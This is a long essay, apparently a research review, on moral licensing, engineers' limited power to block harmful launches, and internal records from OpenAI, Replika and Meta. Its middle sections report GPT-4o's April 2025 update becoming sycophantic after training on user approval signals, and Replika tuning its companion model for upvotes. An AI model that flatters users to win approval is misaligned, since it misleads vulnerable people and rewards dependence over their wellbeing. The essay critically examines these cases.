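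Large studies can reach significance with much smaller effects than small studies can, so if small studies report big effects and large studies report little, selective publication is a likely reason. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, found this pattern in 76 effects from earlier research, after correcting errors such as an effect of about 0.5 that had been entered as more than 3. They then adjusted the average effect, first by fitting a line through the results to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find, which gave a d of −0.05. A second method, which allowed for non-significant results being less likely to be published, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Values between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both.

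Large replications also found little or no licensing. Kuper and Bott list two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found none, and a third, with 3,134, that found a small effect (d = 0.15). A later attempt to repeat Monin and Miller's work found no consistent credential effect, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*. PCI Registered Reports' *Revisiting moral licensing* records that reviewers accepted the plan for that study before any data existed, so a negative result couldn't prevent its publication.

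Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose at random from published experiments that they could run online, which addresses the objection that replicators had picked weak studies. Doctoral students repeated the experiments with 2.5 times as many participants, and the team compared 25 findings with the new results. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing. In the replications, two of the 25 findings did, and one of those was only marginally significant. Five showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed, and the other 18 showed no significant effect.

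### Whether being watched matters

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants are usually alone, which may be why so few found licensing. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect size for licensing was 0.65 when participants knew others would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and about zero.

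Rotella and colleagues suggest that licensing is mainly about reputation. People who have shown others that they are good can risk a small lapse, because observers will judge them less harshly. There is some evidence that observers do this. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reviews earlier findings that people condemn a hit-and-run less if they know the driver has helped the homeless, and that employees tolerate more abuse from a boss who has previously behaved well.

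If licensing depends on reputation, it is more likely to occur in a launch meeting, where everyone may know who built the break reminder, than in an engineer's private decision. Reviewers may also go easier on that team's next proposal and approve a harmful feature, even if the team felt no licence to propose one.

The evidence for this is still thin. The figure for observed participants rests on 11 effects and 546 people, and after correction its plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. The experiments weren't assigned to be watched or unwatched, so the two groups also differed in other ways. Monin and Miller's third experiment points the other way, because a reputation can't help with someone who doesn't know about it, but it had only 30 participants.

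The pooled results don't favour the credentials route either. If a good record works by making a later act look innocent, its effect should be largest when the act is ambiguous, such as choosing between two equally qualified job applicants. Rotella and colleagues did not find a larger effect for ambiguous acts, although their coders may have judged ambiguity differently from the participants.

### Licensing among workers and firms

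*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* describes a workplace experiment that comes closer to a company's situation. The economists List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. Those workers were 24% more likely than the others to neglect their main duties. List and Momeni argued that this was licensing, because the firm's good works made its employees feel entitled to slack off.

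Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, questioned how far that result applies. They pointed out that in an earlier version of the paper the effect was significant only when the notice said that the firm gave "on behalf of all workers". This could mean that people feel licensed only by a good deed they count as partly their own, though the difference between notices with and without those words might also be chance.

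Burbano and Chiles then ran their own experiment, in which online workers had to leave five voicemails. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could compare the calls workers made with the calls they reported. Workers who learned that their employer was socially responsible falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls on average, though they were no less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned. However, workers who said they volunteered for charities cheated more, which fits licensing.

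*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) describes a later experiment in which messages about an employer's ethical or social values also reduced misconduct. But the messages had little effect when workers also learned that the employer might monitor them, perhaps because they felt less trusted.

Like the workplace studies of moral disengagement, these experiments measured misbehaviour towards an employer, not on its behalf. Loyalty to an admirable company could make things worse for users, because an engineer who would never fake a timesheet there might work all weekend on the good-night message.

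*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) studied how companies treat other people. Firms that had acted responsibly were more likely to act irresponsibly afterwards, as Nealon reported for the University of California, and the tendency was stronger under chief executives who tried to project a moral image. Of the findings on moral licensing, this one seems to best describe a safety-minded AI company with a hidden problem.

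A company that does good and later does harm may have done good because it expected trouble, so the pattern doesn't show that the good acts caused the bad ones. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), people who expected to do something that could look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. A firm that knew its next product would draw criticism might fund a charity beforehand for the same reason. Guilt could also lead firms to do good to make up for earlier harm. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship* describes earlier work suggesting that both processes occur.

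### What licensing would predict in an AI company

None of these studies tested a product team at an AI company, so any prediction about one is an extrapolation. If licensing occurs there, the companion-app team should be more willing to approve the good-night message just after shipping the break reminder than it would have been a month earlier. A team that used up its moral credits on the good-night message would need another good deed before the next doubtful feature, whereas credentials needn't run out, so a team might cite the same reminder for years.

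Companies do ship protective features, such as TikTok's screen-time tool, but a questionable launch soon afterwards wouldn't prove moral licensing. For example, a team might add a reminder to log off at night, then a message that tempts users to stay. The safety staff may have got the reminder approved by agreeing not to oppose the next growth feature, a bargain that doesn't require anyone to feel entitled to anything. The reminder may also have made the message less dangerous. If it gets people off the app at midnight, the team can reasonably worry less about the message. As with other justifications, it matters whether the team has checked that the reminder works.

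Applied to a whole company, moral licensing predicts that employees who think their employer is unusually careful will accept risks they would question elsewhere. The argument "If we don't build it, someone less responsible will" is closer to advantageous comparison, one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, than to licensing, because it relies on a competitor's faults rather than the company's own good deeds. An example of licensing would be an employee saying that a company with such a large safety team has earned some trust on a risky decision.

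A company would struggle to measure moral licensing in its own staff. If the effect size is d = 0.15, as in the largest replication that Kuper and Bott list, a test needs about 700 people per group to detect it reliably. A company that split 300 product staff into two groups would miss the effect about three times in four.

### The case for consistency

Much older theories in psychology predict the reverse. People who notice themselves behaving well may conclude that they are the sort of person who behaves well, and keep doing so. On this view, a team that ships the break reminder should find the good-night message harder to approve, because it now sees itself as protecting people's sleep. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues note in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024) that experiments have found both patterns.

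Researchers have suggested conditions that might determine whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency. In Donnelly and colleagues' summary, licensing is more likely after a recent, specific act that required little sacrifice, and consistency is more likely when people think about their lasting traits or have made a real sacrifice. Feeling that one has made progress towards a goal is supposed to encourage licensing, while feeling committed to the goal is supposed to encourage restraint. So thinking "we shipped the reminder last month" might loosen a team's standards, and thinking "we don't use guilt to keep people here" might tighten them. Giving up some daily users for the sake of the reminder should tighten them further. But Donnelly and colleagues say the conditions aren't well understood, and the proposals come from the same literature that has replicated so poorly.

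Their replications supported moral consistency somewhat more than licensing, although the five findings concerned charity and the environment, where participants had little to lose by being good. Ormiston and Wong's result is a reason for doubt, since the shift toward irresponsible conduct was stronger in firms whose leaders displayed their morality most openly.

A public moral identity can also restrain a company however its staff see themselves. If the companion-app company has publicly promised not to use guilt to keep people talking, an engineer who dislikes the good-night message can quote the promise in the launch meeting, and a journalist can quote it afterwards. How much this helps depends on whether the promise is specific enough to break. "We care about your wellbeing" would rule out very little, and a team could even cite it in favour of the message.

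## Engineers who see the harm but cannot stop it

An engineer who quotes the company's promise in a launch meeting may still be overruled. According to the main alternative to the psychological explanations, people on product teams usually see the harm and make no excuses for it, but lack the power, time or job security to stop it. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o fits that description, since it went ahead over the Model Behavior team's objection. If most harmful launches are like that one, teaching engineers to notice harm will achieve little.

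### The Manchester interviews

For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (2026), Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins interviewed AI and software engineers from start-ups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis. One category, "ethical awareness without ethical agency", covered every participant, whatever their experience, employer or specialism. The engineers knew about harms and often wanted to prevent them, but their knowledge did not change the product.

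According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers found five obstacles:

- Many engineers work far from the people who use the product, which fragments responsibility.
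- Tools and tick-boxes take the place of ethical judgement.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

The result is what the researchers call compliance theatre, in which an organisation produces policies and reports that signal a commitment to ethics but does not consistently act on it. For example, a data scientist whom Griffin interviewed for a different study was fairly sure what needed to be done about an ethical problem, but the company had made commitments to customers and there was no time. The task became to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time".

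Vlasceanu and her co-authors conclude that more ethics training won't solve the problem, because the engineers already know and care. But two of their five obstacles, lack of training and motivation weakened by commercial pressure, aren't really about power. The first is a gap in skill that training might narrow. The second changes the engineer as well as the workplace, and an engineer who no longer minds a harm wouldn't stop a launch even if the company gave them the power to.

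Because the category fits every participant, there is also nobody to compare them with. To show that a lack of power keeps engineers' concerns out of products, researchers would need to include some engineers who had power and see whether they used it. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which could show how common the problem is but would still depend on engineers' self-reports.

### Which concerns engineers can resolve

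In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) describe the limits of engineers' influence in more detail. In 2022 they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on and, if so, what they did. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Because respondents volunteered, the study can't show how common such concerns are. Military uses, privacy and advertising came up most often, and two people mentioned addictive products.

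Engineers found a concern harder to resolve the more of the business it called into question, as these cases from the interviews illustrate.

| What the concern questioned | The case | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug | An engineer noticed an error affecting the safety of construction cranes | The firm investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates would have denied some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, the engineer's manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
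| A product | A lender wanted a model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left, and doubted that the firm could deploy the model alone |
| The whole business | An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending | The engineer saw no point in asking the founders to shut down |

Engagement-driven products tend to raise the harder kinds of concern. If the hypothetical companion app sends its good-night message twice by mistake, an engineer can probably fix it that afternoon. An engineer who objects to the message itself is asking the growth manager to give up part of a target, and one who objects to software that encourages lonely people to become attached to it is asking the company to sell a different product.

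Some engineers got their way by not mentioning ethics. One researcher worried about how a system that identified people in pictures would be used, and persuaded managers to build one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. The researcher told them that the team was too understaffed for the harder task. Anyone who later read the project's records would find a staffing decision and might conclude that the ethical question had faded from view, even though the researcher had seen it clearly and recast it in terms managers would accept.

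Personal circumstances also mattered a great deal. Engineers found it easier to refuse work if they had savings, parents who could help, or no dependants, and one could leave because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. In the United States, an engineer who quits while on an employer-sponsored visa may have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Some respondents also found it harder to object to a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

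*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) concludes that helping individual workers spot problems isn't enough, because they often lack the power to decide, and the people with that power have other incentives. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues much the same about civilian AI research that ends up in military and surveillance systems.

### Staff whose job is ethics

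People with "ethics" or "responsible AI" in their job description do not necessarily have more influence. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers met little open opposition. Product teams were mostly agreeable, and one interviewee recalled that everybody said they were happy to help.

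The help often stopped when it threatened a launch. Companies organised work and rewards around releasing products, so a problem that would take long to fix might go unaddressed. Ethics workers also struggled to show results in figures, because a harm that never happens doesn't appear on a chart the way a growth team's one-point rise in the return rate does. Companies also reorganised teams so often that ethics workers kept losing the colleagues they had won over, along with those colleagues' knowledge.

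Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, a term from organisational sociology for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does or achieves. A company can publish principles that its teams ignore, or its teams can faithfully follow a procedure that has little effect on the product. Without organisational support, ethics workers relied on persuasion and personally bore the risk of raising problems, which was especially damaging for those from marginalised backgrounds. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* adds that the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary contracts, and a contractor has even less standing to delay a launch.

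The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed the workplaces where speaking is riskiest.

### Blocked, or unsure what to do

In interviews also from 2022, Griffin asked 40 AI developers around the world whether, in the previous five years, they had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was while working with a model or a set of data. Of the 37 who answered, 27 said they had. Only four developers described what she calls ethical distress, meaning that they knew the right course but something prevented them from taking it. One had worked on a model for a bank that offered women much less credit than men, and took the problem to a manager, who replied that "it is what it is". Three of the four left their team or company as a result.

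Uncertainty might therefore be a more common problem than powerlessness, but the comparison isn't fair because Griffin asked about uncertainty, and the four cases of distress came up in the answers. Asking directly about being overruled might have revealed many more cases.

The interviewer also asked the same developers whether they could pause a project, or pull part of it from production, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. The Manchester researchers think engineers lack this power. When asked whether developers in their role should have it, 16 said yes, but 18, about half of those who answered, thought developers should only be able to refer the matter upwards.

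Griffin and her co-authors conclude that developers have the will and considerable freedom to act ethically but lack the skill. This is almost the opposite of the Manchester finding. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as power. A developer who can pause a model to look for bias may still be unable to veto an engagement feature that works as the company intended.

### The decision to speak

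An engineer who has a concern must first decide whether to raise it. One engineer told Vlasceanu and her co-authors that the concerns in that workplace were all valid but that "none of them get raised". In a 2001 paper on workers who had suffered injustice, the management scholars Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished silence out of fear, which they called quiescence, from silence out of resignation, which they called acquiescence. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, the reason for silence they heard most often was the fear of being seen in a bad light.

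An engineer who is deciding whether to speak also has to consider how likely managers are to listen. If p is the chance that an objection changes the decision, and b and c are, as in the volunteer's dilemma, the value of the fix to the engineer and the expected loss from speaking, then speaking is worthwhile when

p × b > c.

Suppose an engineer would give up $10,000 to have the good-night message dropped, and thinks that objecting carries a 5% risk of losing the job. If losing it would mean $30,000 in lost income before finding another, the expected loss is $1,500, and the engineer should speak up if the chance of success is above 15%. A colleague on a visa may care just as much about users and agree completely about the message, but might have to leave the country after losing the job, so the loss could be more like $120,000. The expected loss is then $6,000, and the colleague needs a 60%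 chance of success.

People don't usually make this calculation. One of Widder's interviewees called raising a concern with a client one of the most terrifying moments of his life, and fear like that can stop people from objecting before they weigh anything. Others speak up even when they are unlikely to succeed, because they would be ashamed not to. But the inequality shows why promising not to punish objectors may change little. If engineers think p is close to zero, even a small personal loss is enough to keep them quiet.

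Their estimate of p can also be wrong. Suppose managers would drop the message in three cases out of ten if someone objected, but engineers believe the figure is one in twenty. If nobody objects because of that belief, the engineers never learn that it is wrong. In a workplace where valid concerns never get raised, engineers' belief that they are powerless rests partly on a prediction they haven't tested.

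The most recent figures on silence come from a Movchan Agency survey that Mousicos (2026) describes in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing shares in the company. The 82% figure calls for caution because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. It also covered any occasion, and most people in any profession have probably kept quiet in a meeting at least once.

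### Leaving

Engineers who can't win an argument can resign. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the choice between leaving a declining organisation and complaining from inside it in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. But a believable threat to leave can make managers take a complaint seriously.

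Widder and colleagues found examples of both effects. An engineer working on hospital software refused to rush out an update he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Another interviewee thought ultimatums work better when many employees make them together, since a company can replace one engineer more easily than a whole team. Only one of the 21 interviewees had tried to organise a union, and he had done it alone.

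Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Another respondent turned down a contract, but the company hired someone else, and he later wished he had taken the work and done it badly. A few people did something similar. One engineer, whose employer wanted a system to get past spam filters, deliberately built a poor one. Such sabotage is dishonest, and it leaves managers unaware that anyone objected.

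Resignations can quickly reduce the number of objectors at a company. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 engineers object to its engagement features. Each year, half of the objectors and a tenth of the others leave. Only a fifth of their replacements are objectors, because people who dislike the product tend not to apply. The company has about 19 objectors after one year and about 13 after two. A researcher who surveyed the staff at the start and the end would see concern fall by more than half and might attribute this to ethical fading or moral disengagement, even though no one had changed their mind.

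An objector whom managers always overrule prevents nothing by staying and keeps contributing skilled work. Leaving makes most sense for engineers who are hard to replace or have little influence inside the company, and staying for those who sometimes change a decision. But an engineer who wants to keep a well-paid job has a motive to overestimate their influence.

### When powerlessness is an excuse

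An engineer who says "I knew, but I couldn't stop it" about a harmful launch gives a more flattering account than one who says "It never occurred to me" or "I wanted the bonus". It is also displacement of responsibility, and *Excuses, excuses* rejects compulsion as a defence where developers have some discretion. One of Widder's interviewees described a real constraint on people with families or medical conditions to worry about, but also a temptation to exaggerate it. He said that "you kind of are able to talk yourself into" having no choice.

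Interviews may also overstate how aware engineers are of ethical issues while they work, since an hour of questions about ethics could itself create that awareness. In *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), developers voiced ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but these concerns were detached from their current work. None of the project teams had discussed how their systems might affect people, although one was building a test that could contribute to diagnoses of memory illness. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* typically thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations or the law.

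Group discussions have a similar weakness, because people who haven't thought about ethics have good reason to keep quiet among colleagues who have. Fantus and colleagues held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 medical AI developers and researchers at American universities. Most recognised ethical problems and said they lacked the training and support to deal with them. But one participant stayed silent until the facilitator asked for a response, and then admitted not knowing "what the problems are". Another said they focused on accuracy and not really on ethics. A less attentive facilitator might have reported that everyone was aware of the problems.

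The best evidence that some engineers really are powerless is the jobs they gave up and the distress they suffered. Several of Widder's interviewees resigned, one spent weeks in bed with depression after his objections failed, and another was so upset by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. We would not expect people who had successfully excused their own conduct to suffer like this. However, the study recruited people with ethical concerns, so it provides no evidence about colleagues who stayed and were untroubled.

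Powerlessness also can't explain the behaviour of whoever approved the launch, because that person could have stopped the good-night message even if an engineer couldn't. That person may feel trapped too, by investors or competitors. One interviewee recalled an employer that sold user data when it ran short of money, and said that almost everyone would rather do "something uncomfortable" than close the business. Selling the data was a choice made under pressure, and ethical fading or moral disengagement may well have made that choice easier.

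### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results, so a company could test them by giving each member of some randomly chosen teams the right to delay a launch by two weeks, with no penalty and no mention in performance reviews. It could also remind some teams of a known harm shortly before the decision, as in the test for ethical fading.

| Main cause | A reminder of the harm | A protected right to delay |
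| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical fading | More people object | Few people use it |
| Moral disengagement | Few people object, and most have an answer ready | Few people use it, and those who said they had no choice give a new reason |
| Lack of power | Little changes, because people already knew | Many people use it |

Some teams should receive both changes, because neither will do much by itself if people no longer see a harm and also lack the power to stop a launch.

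Few companies would agree to this, but ordinary events sometimes change engineers' power without changing what they know. An engineer who receives permanent residence no longer depends on an employer for the right to stay in the country, and one whose shares have vested can't lose them by being fired. If fear was keeping these engineers quiet, they should begin to object, refuse work or resign soon afterwards. Engineers also gain seniority and confidence over the years, but those gradual changes would be hard-pressed to explain a sudden rise in objections within weeks of a vesting date.

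## What company records show about real product decisions

Companies rarely give researchers access to internal records such as vesting dates. Outsiders rely on material that leaks or comes out in court, such as chat messages, launch reviews and the recollections of former staff. The fullest record of this kind for an AI product concerns the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

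### The making of the April 2025 update

The update grew out of a training method that had already succeeded. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers side by side millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices. People who worked on the model described the results to the Wall Street Journal for an article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. The number of daily users also rose, which one person called a "wow" bump.

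Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them. Ethical fading therefore can't describe the whole company, though it may describe the people who didn't act on the warnings. Staff could see on dashboards how much GPT-4o added to daily use, and the company promoted the figures in town-hall meetings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Engineers therefore had figures for the increase in use but none for harm to users. No public account records how colleagues answered the warnings. Their answers would help show whether they excused the risk or honestly doubted it.

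In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. The emails didn't show how common the problem was. The company's investigations team might have found out, but its job was to look for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. Responsibility diffuses easily when a harm falls outside every team's job, but that is at most part of the explanation here, because Altman gave the question to particular people.

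A week after the launch, OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more flattering. A new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback, according to Georgetown Law. This is a real example of the problem of many hands. Unlike the staff of the hypothetical companion app, OpenAI's staff tested the combined changes, but they had no measure of the harm.

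People at OpenAI knew that a measure of sycophancy would be useful. The company's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its researchers were already working on tests, and its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. But the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI treated flattery as part of the model's general behaviour, which it reviewed less formally. This way of sorting risks looks more like ethical fading than anything else in the record, because it let people who cared about users discuss flattery as a matter of style rather than safety.

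### The decision to ship

The candidate that won the A/B test was called HH internally. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss HH's sycophancy. But OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, while others said the model "felt" slightly off.

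Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but described it more vaguely to the people making the decision. If those people heard the word "sycophancy", they overrode a specific warning about behavior that the company's own rules discouraged. They may instead have heard only "slightly off", which presented a possible harm as a matter of taste.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later said this was the wrong call. Its description of the choice compares strong evidence with weak evidence and leaves out the users who might be hurt. Ethical fading would produce such a description, but so would an honest misjudgement. OpenAI was also writing just after a public embarrassment, when either explanation was more comfortable than admitting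 it had knowingly put growth first.

Whether the misjudgement was reasonable depends on how often testers raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 updates in 100 are seriously harmful, and that testers say all 4 feel off but say the same about 24 of the 96 harmless ones. Only 4 of their 28 warnings, or one in seven, would then come before real harm. A manager who had shipped safely after several such warnings might sensibly doubt the next one. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and a one-in-seven chance of harming some of them seems a good reason to test for another two weeks, even if the manager is right that the warning is probably a false alarm.

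Lack of power best explains the testers' case. They could give an opinion, but they had no stop authority, which is the recognised power to halt a launch without the consent of those who want it. OpenAI later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It probably would not have needed to promise this if the testers' objections could already block a launch in April.

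### The return to the March version

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users mocked its flattery over the weekend, and by late Sunday the company had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began withdrawing the model completely, which took about a day. Its staff could evidently reverse a release quickly once the problem was public and embarrassing.

The replacement, known internally as GG, was the version from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. But GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. The model remained sycophantic after the rollback, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished.

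It is harder to call this step an oversight. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns raised by sycophancy. It also told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". That was presumably true compared with HH, but HH set a low standard, and Bandura's advantageous comparison works this way. Altman's word "annoying" suggests a more innocent reading, in which the company's leaders may have thought of GG's flattery as an irritating flaw without connecting it to the emails they had received in March. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether anyone proposed going back to a version before GG, and what they were told.

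OpenAI put more resources into the problem that spring, under an internal alert called a "code orange". In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a talk to staff about protecting vulnerable users. Employees then messaged him or came up to him at lunch to say how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. The talk may have reminded them of something they had lost sight of, but people who had been worried all along would have had just as much reason to thank him.

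### The October 2025 "Code Orange"

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another "Code Orange", this time about growth. He told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot, GPT-5, wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users. That month, OpenAI also published its estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its leaders must have known about the harm by then, though a team working towards the 5% goal might still have considered only the growth figure.

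Altman justified making ChatGPT friendlier again by saying that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and there was evidence for this. OpenAI reported that changes to GPT-5 had made replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines 65% less frequent. Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a clear improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

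So Altman was partly right, but the remaining weaknesses concerned long conversations and dependence, and a push for more daily use could easily make them worse. A company confident in its improvements could have tied the 5% goal to a guardrail metric for dependence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe only one of the memo's goals, so the company may have done this.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o is a clearer case of people knowing about a harm and justifying it. The company tried to retire the model in August but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. In late October, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was causing some users harm they didn't want, but promised to keep it for paying adults for the time being. The argument that adults should be free to choose the model had some merit, since one man who defended it said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. That argument doesn't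 explain why only adults paying at least $20 a month had the choice, though the expense of running the model might.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said use had dwindled. In internal meetings, officials also said they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. The company gave the ethical reason in private, whereas readers of company records tend to assume that the public reason is the noble one and the private reason is money.

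Meanwhile, OpenAI had returned to its earlier method. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The company said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review. Engineers often return to a method after fixing what went wrong, so the memo is evidence of an excuse only if people at OpenAI had reason to think the fix was inadequate. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it, which may or may not have meant making it safer.

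### The Replika dispute

Five years earlier, OpenAI staff who worried about emotional dependence had apparently had more success. Gretchen Krueger and her colleagues argued in memos and on Slack over whether Replika should be allowed to use the company's technology. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* lists the new content guidelines under 15 November of that year.

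Replika had reasons of its own to leave OpenAI, so its departure doesn't necessarily mean that the objectors won. In *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API и что из этого вышло* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API and what came of it"), Replika engineer Fedorenko listed three drawbacks of using OpenAI's model: Replika had to pay for it, couldn't experiment on it directly, and had to obey the terms of use. Only the last could reflect the concerns of OpenAI's staff. The Decoder reports that Replika's maker said it wanted to add features faster and control the model better, and suggests OpenAI's limits on sexual content as another possible reason.

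OpenAI said it imposed the ban because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. That reason concerns the accuracy of filters and would apply even if no user had ever grown attached to a chatbot. OpenAI also said it intended to allow some of the banned content as the system improved, so its October 2025 plan to allow erotic conversations for adults was not simply a broken promise.

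Replika still depended on engagement after its split with OpenAI. Fedorenko explains that his team built its own, smaller model and trained it on old replies from OpenAI's model that users had upvoted. The team aimed to increase the share of replies that got an upvote. Replika was thus tuning a companion for its users' approval years before OpenAI released HH.

Even so, the contrast between 2020 and 2025 suggests that staff in 2025 were more likely to lack power than to be unable to see the harm. In 2020, staff were questioning another company's product, and the most OpenAI stood to lose was a customer. In September 2021 it also shut down Samantha, a companion chatbot that the developer Jason Rohrer had built on its technology (NDTV, 2021). In 2025, staff were objecting to an update of OpenAI's own main product, which had done well in an A/B test. But OpenAI's staff had changed as well as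 its incentives. After ChatGPT's success, it hired thousands of people, many from companies that work to keep users on a screen. They may have seen less wrong with an engaging chatbot than Krueger did.

### Meta's records

Lawsuits have produced far more material about social media companies than about AI companies. It consists of allegations by plaintiffs' lawyers, sworn testimony from witnesses, and documents that employees wrote as part of their work. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

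All three appear in a brief against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat that a court partly unsealed in November 2025. According to KGUN 9's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*, the plaintiffs allege that Meta knew its products put young people at risk, failed to tell Congress and refused to make safety fixes. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before a 17th led to suspension. Her testimony describes a rule, so it can be checked against other records.

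The brief also quotes Brian Boland, a former Meta vice-president, on how the company treated user safety: "It's not something they think about. And I really think they don't care." His first sentence describes something like ethical fading, and his second describes indifference. Boland resigned in 2020 and was giving his opinion of what other people thought, so his remarks can't establish which it was. Meta replied that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and pointed to a decade of work on protecting teenagers. Snapchat said the allegations misrepresented its platform, and Google called the allegations about YouTube "simply not true".

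Norring, whose son died after taking a counterfeit pill from a dealer he met through Snapchat, submitted a packet of internal company messages with her testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee (Norring, 2026). In a 2023 exchange, Meta employees complained that the company was optimising teenagers' feeds for engagement and would do anything but stop. "The whole company is set up to avoid this problem," one wrote, explaining that one team ranked posts for engagement and another then tried to repair the damage. A colleague joked that regulators had told Meta to stop optimising for engagement and Meta had replied, "we have built 30 tools!"

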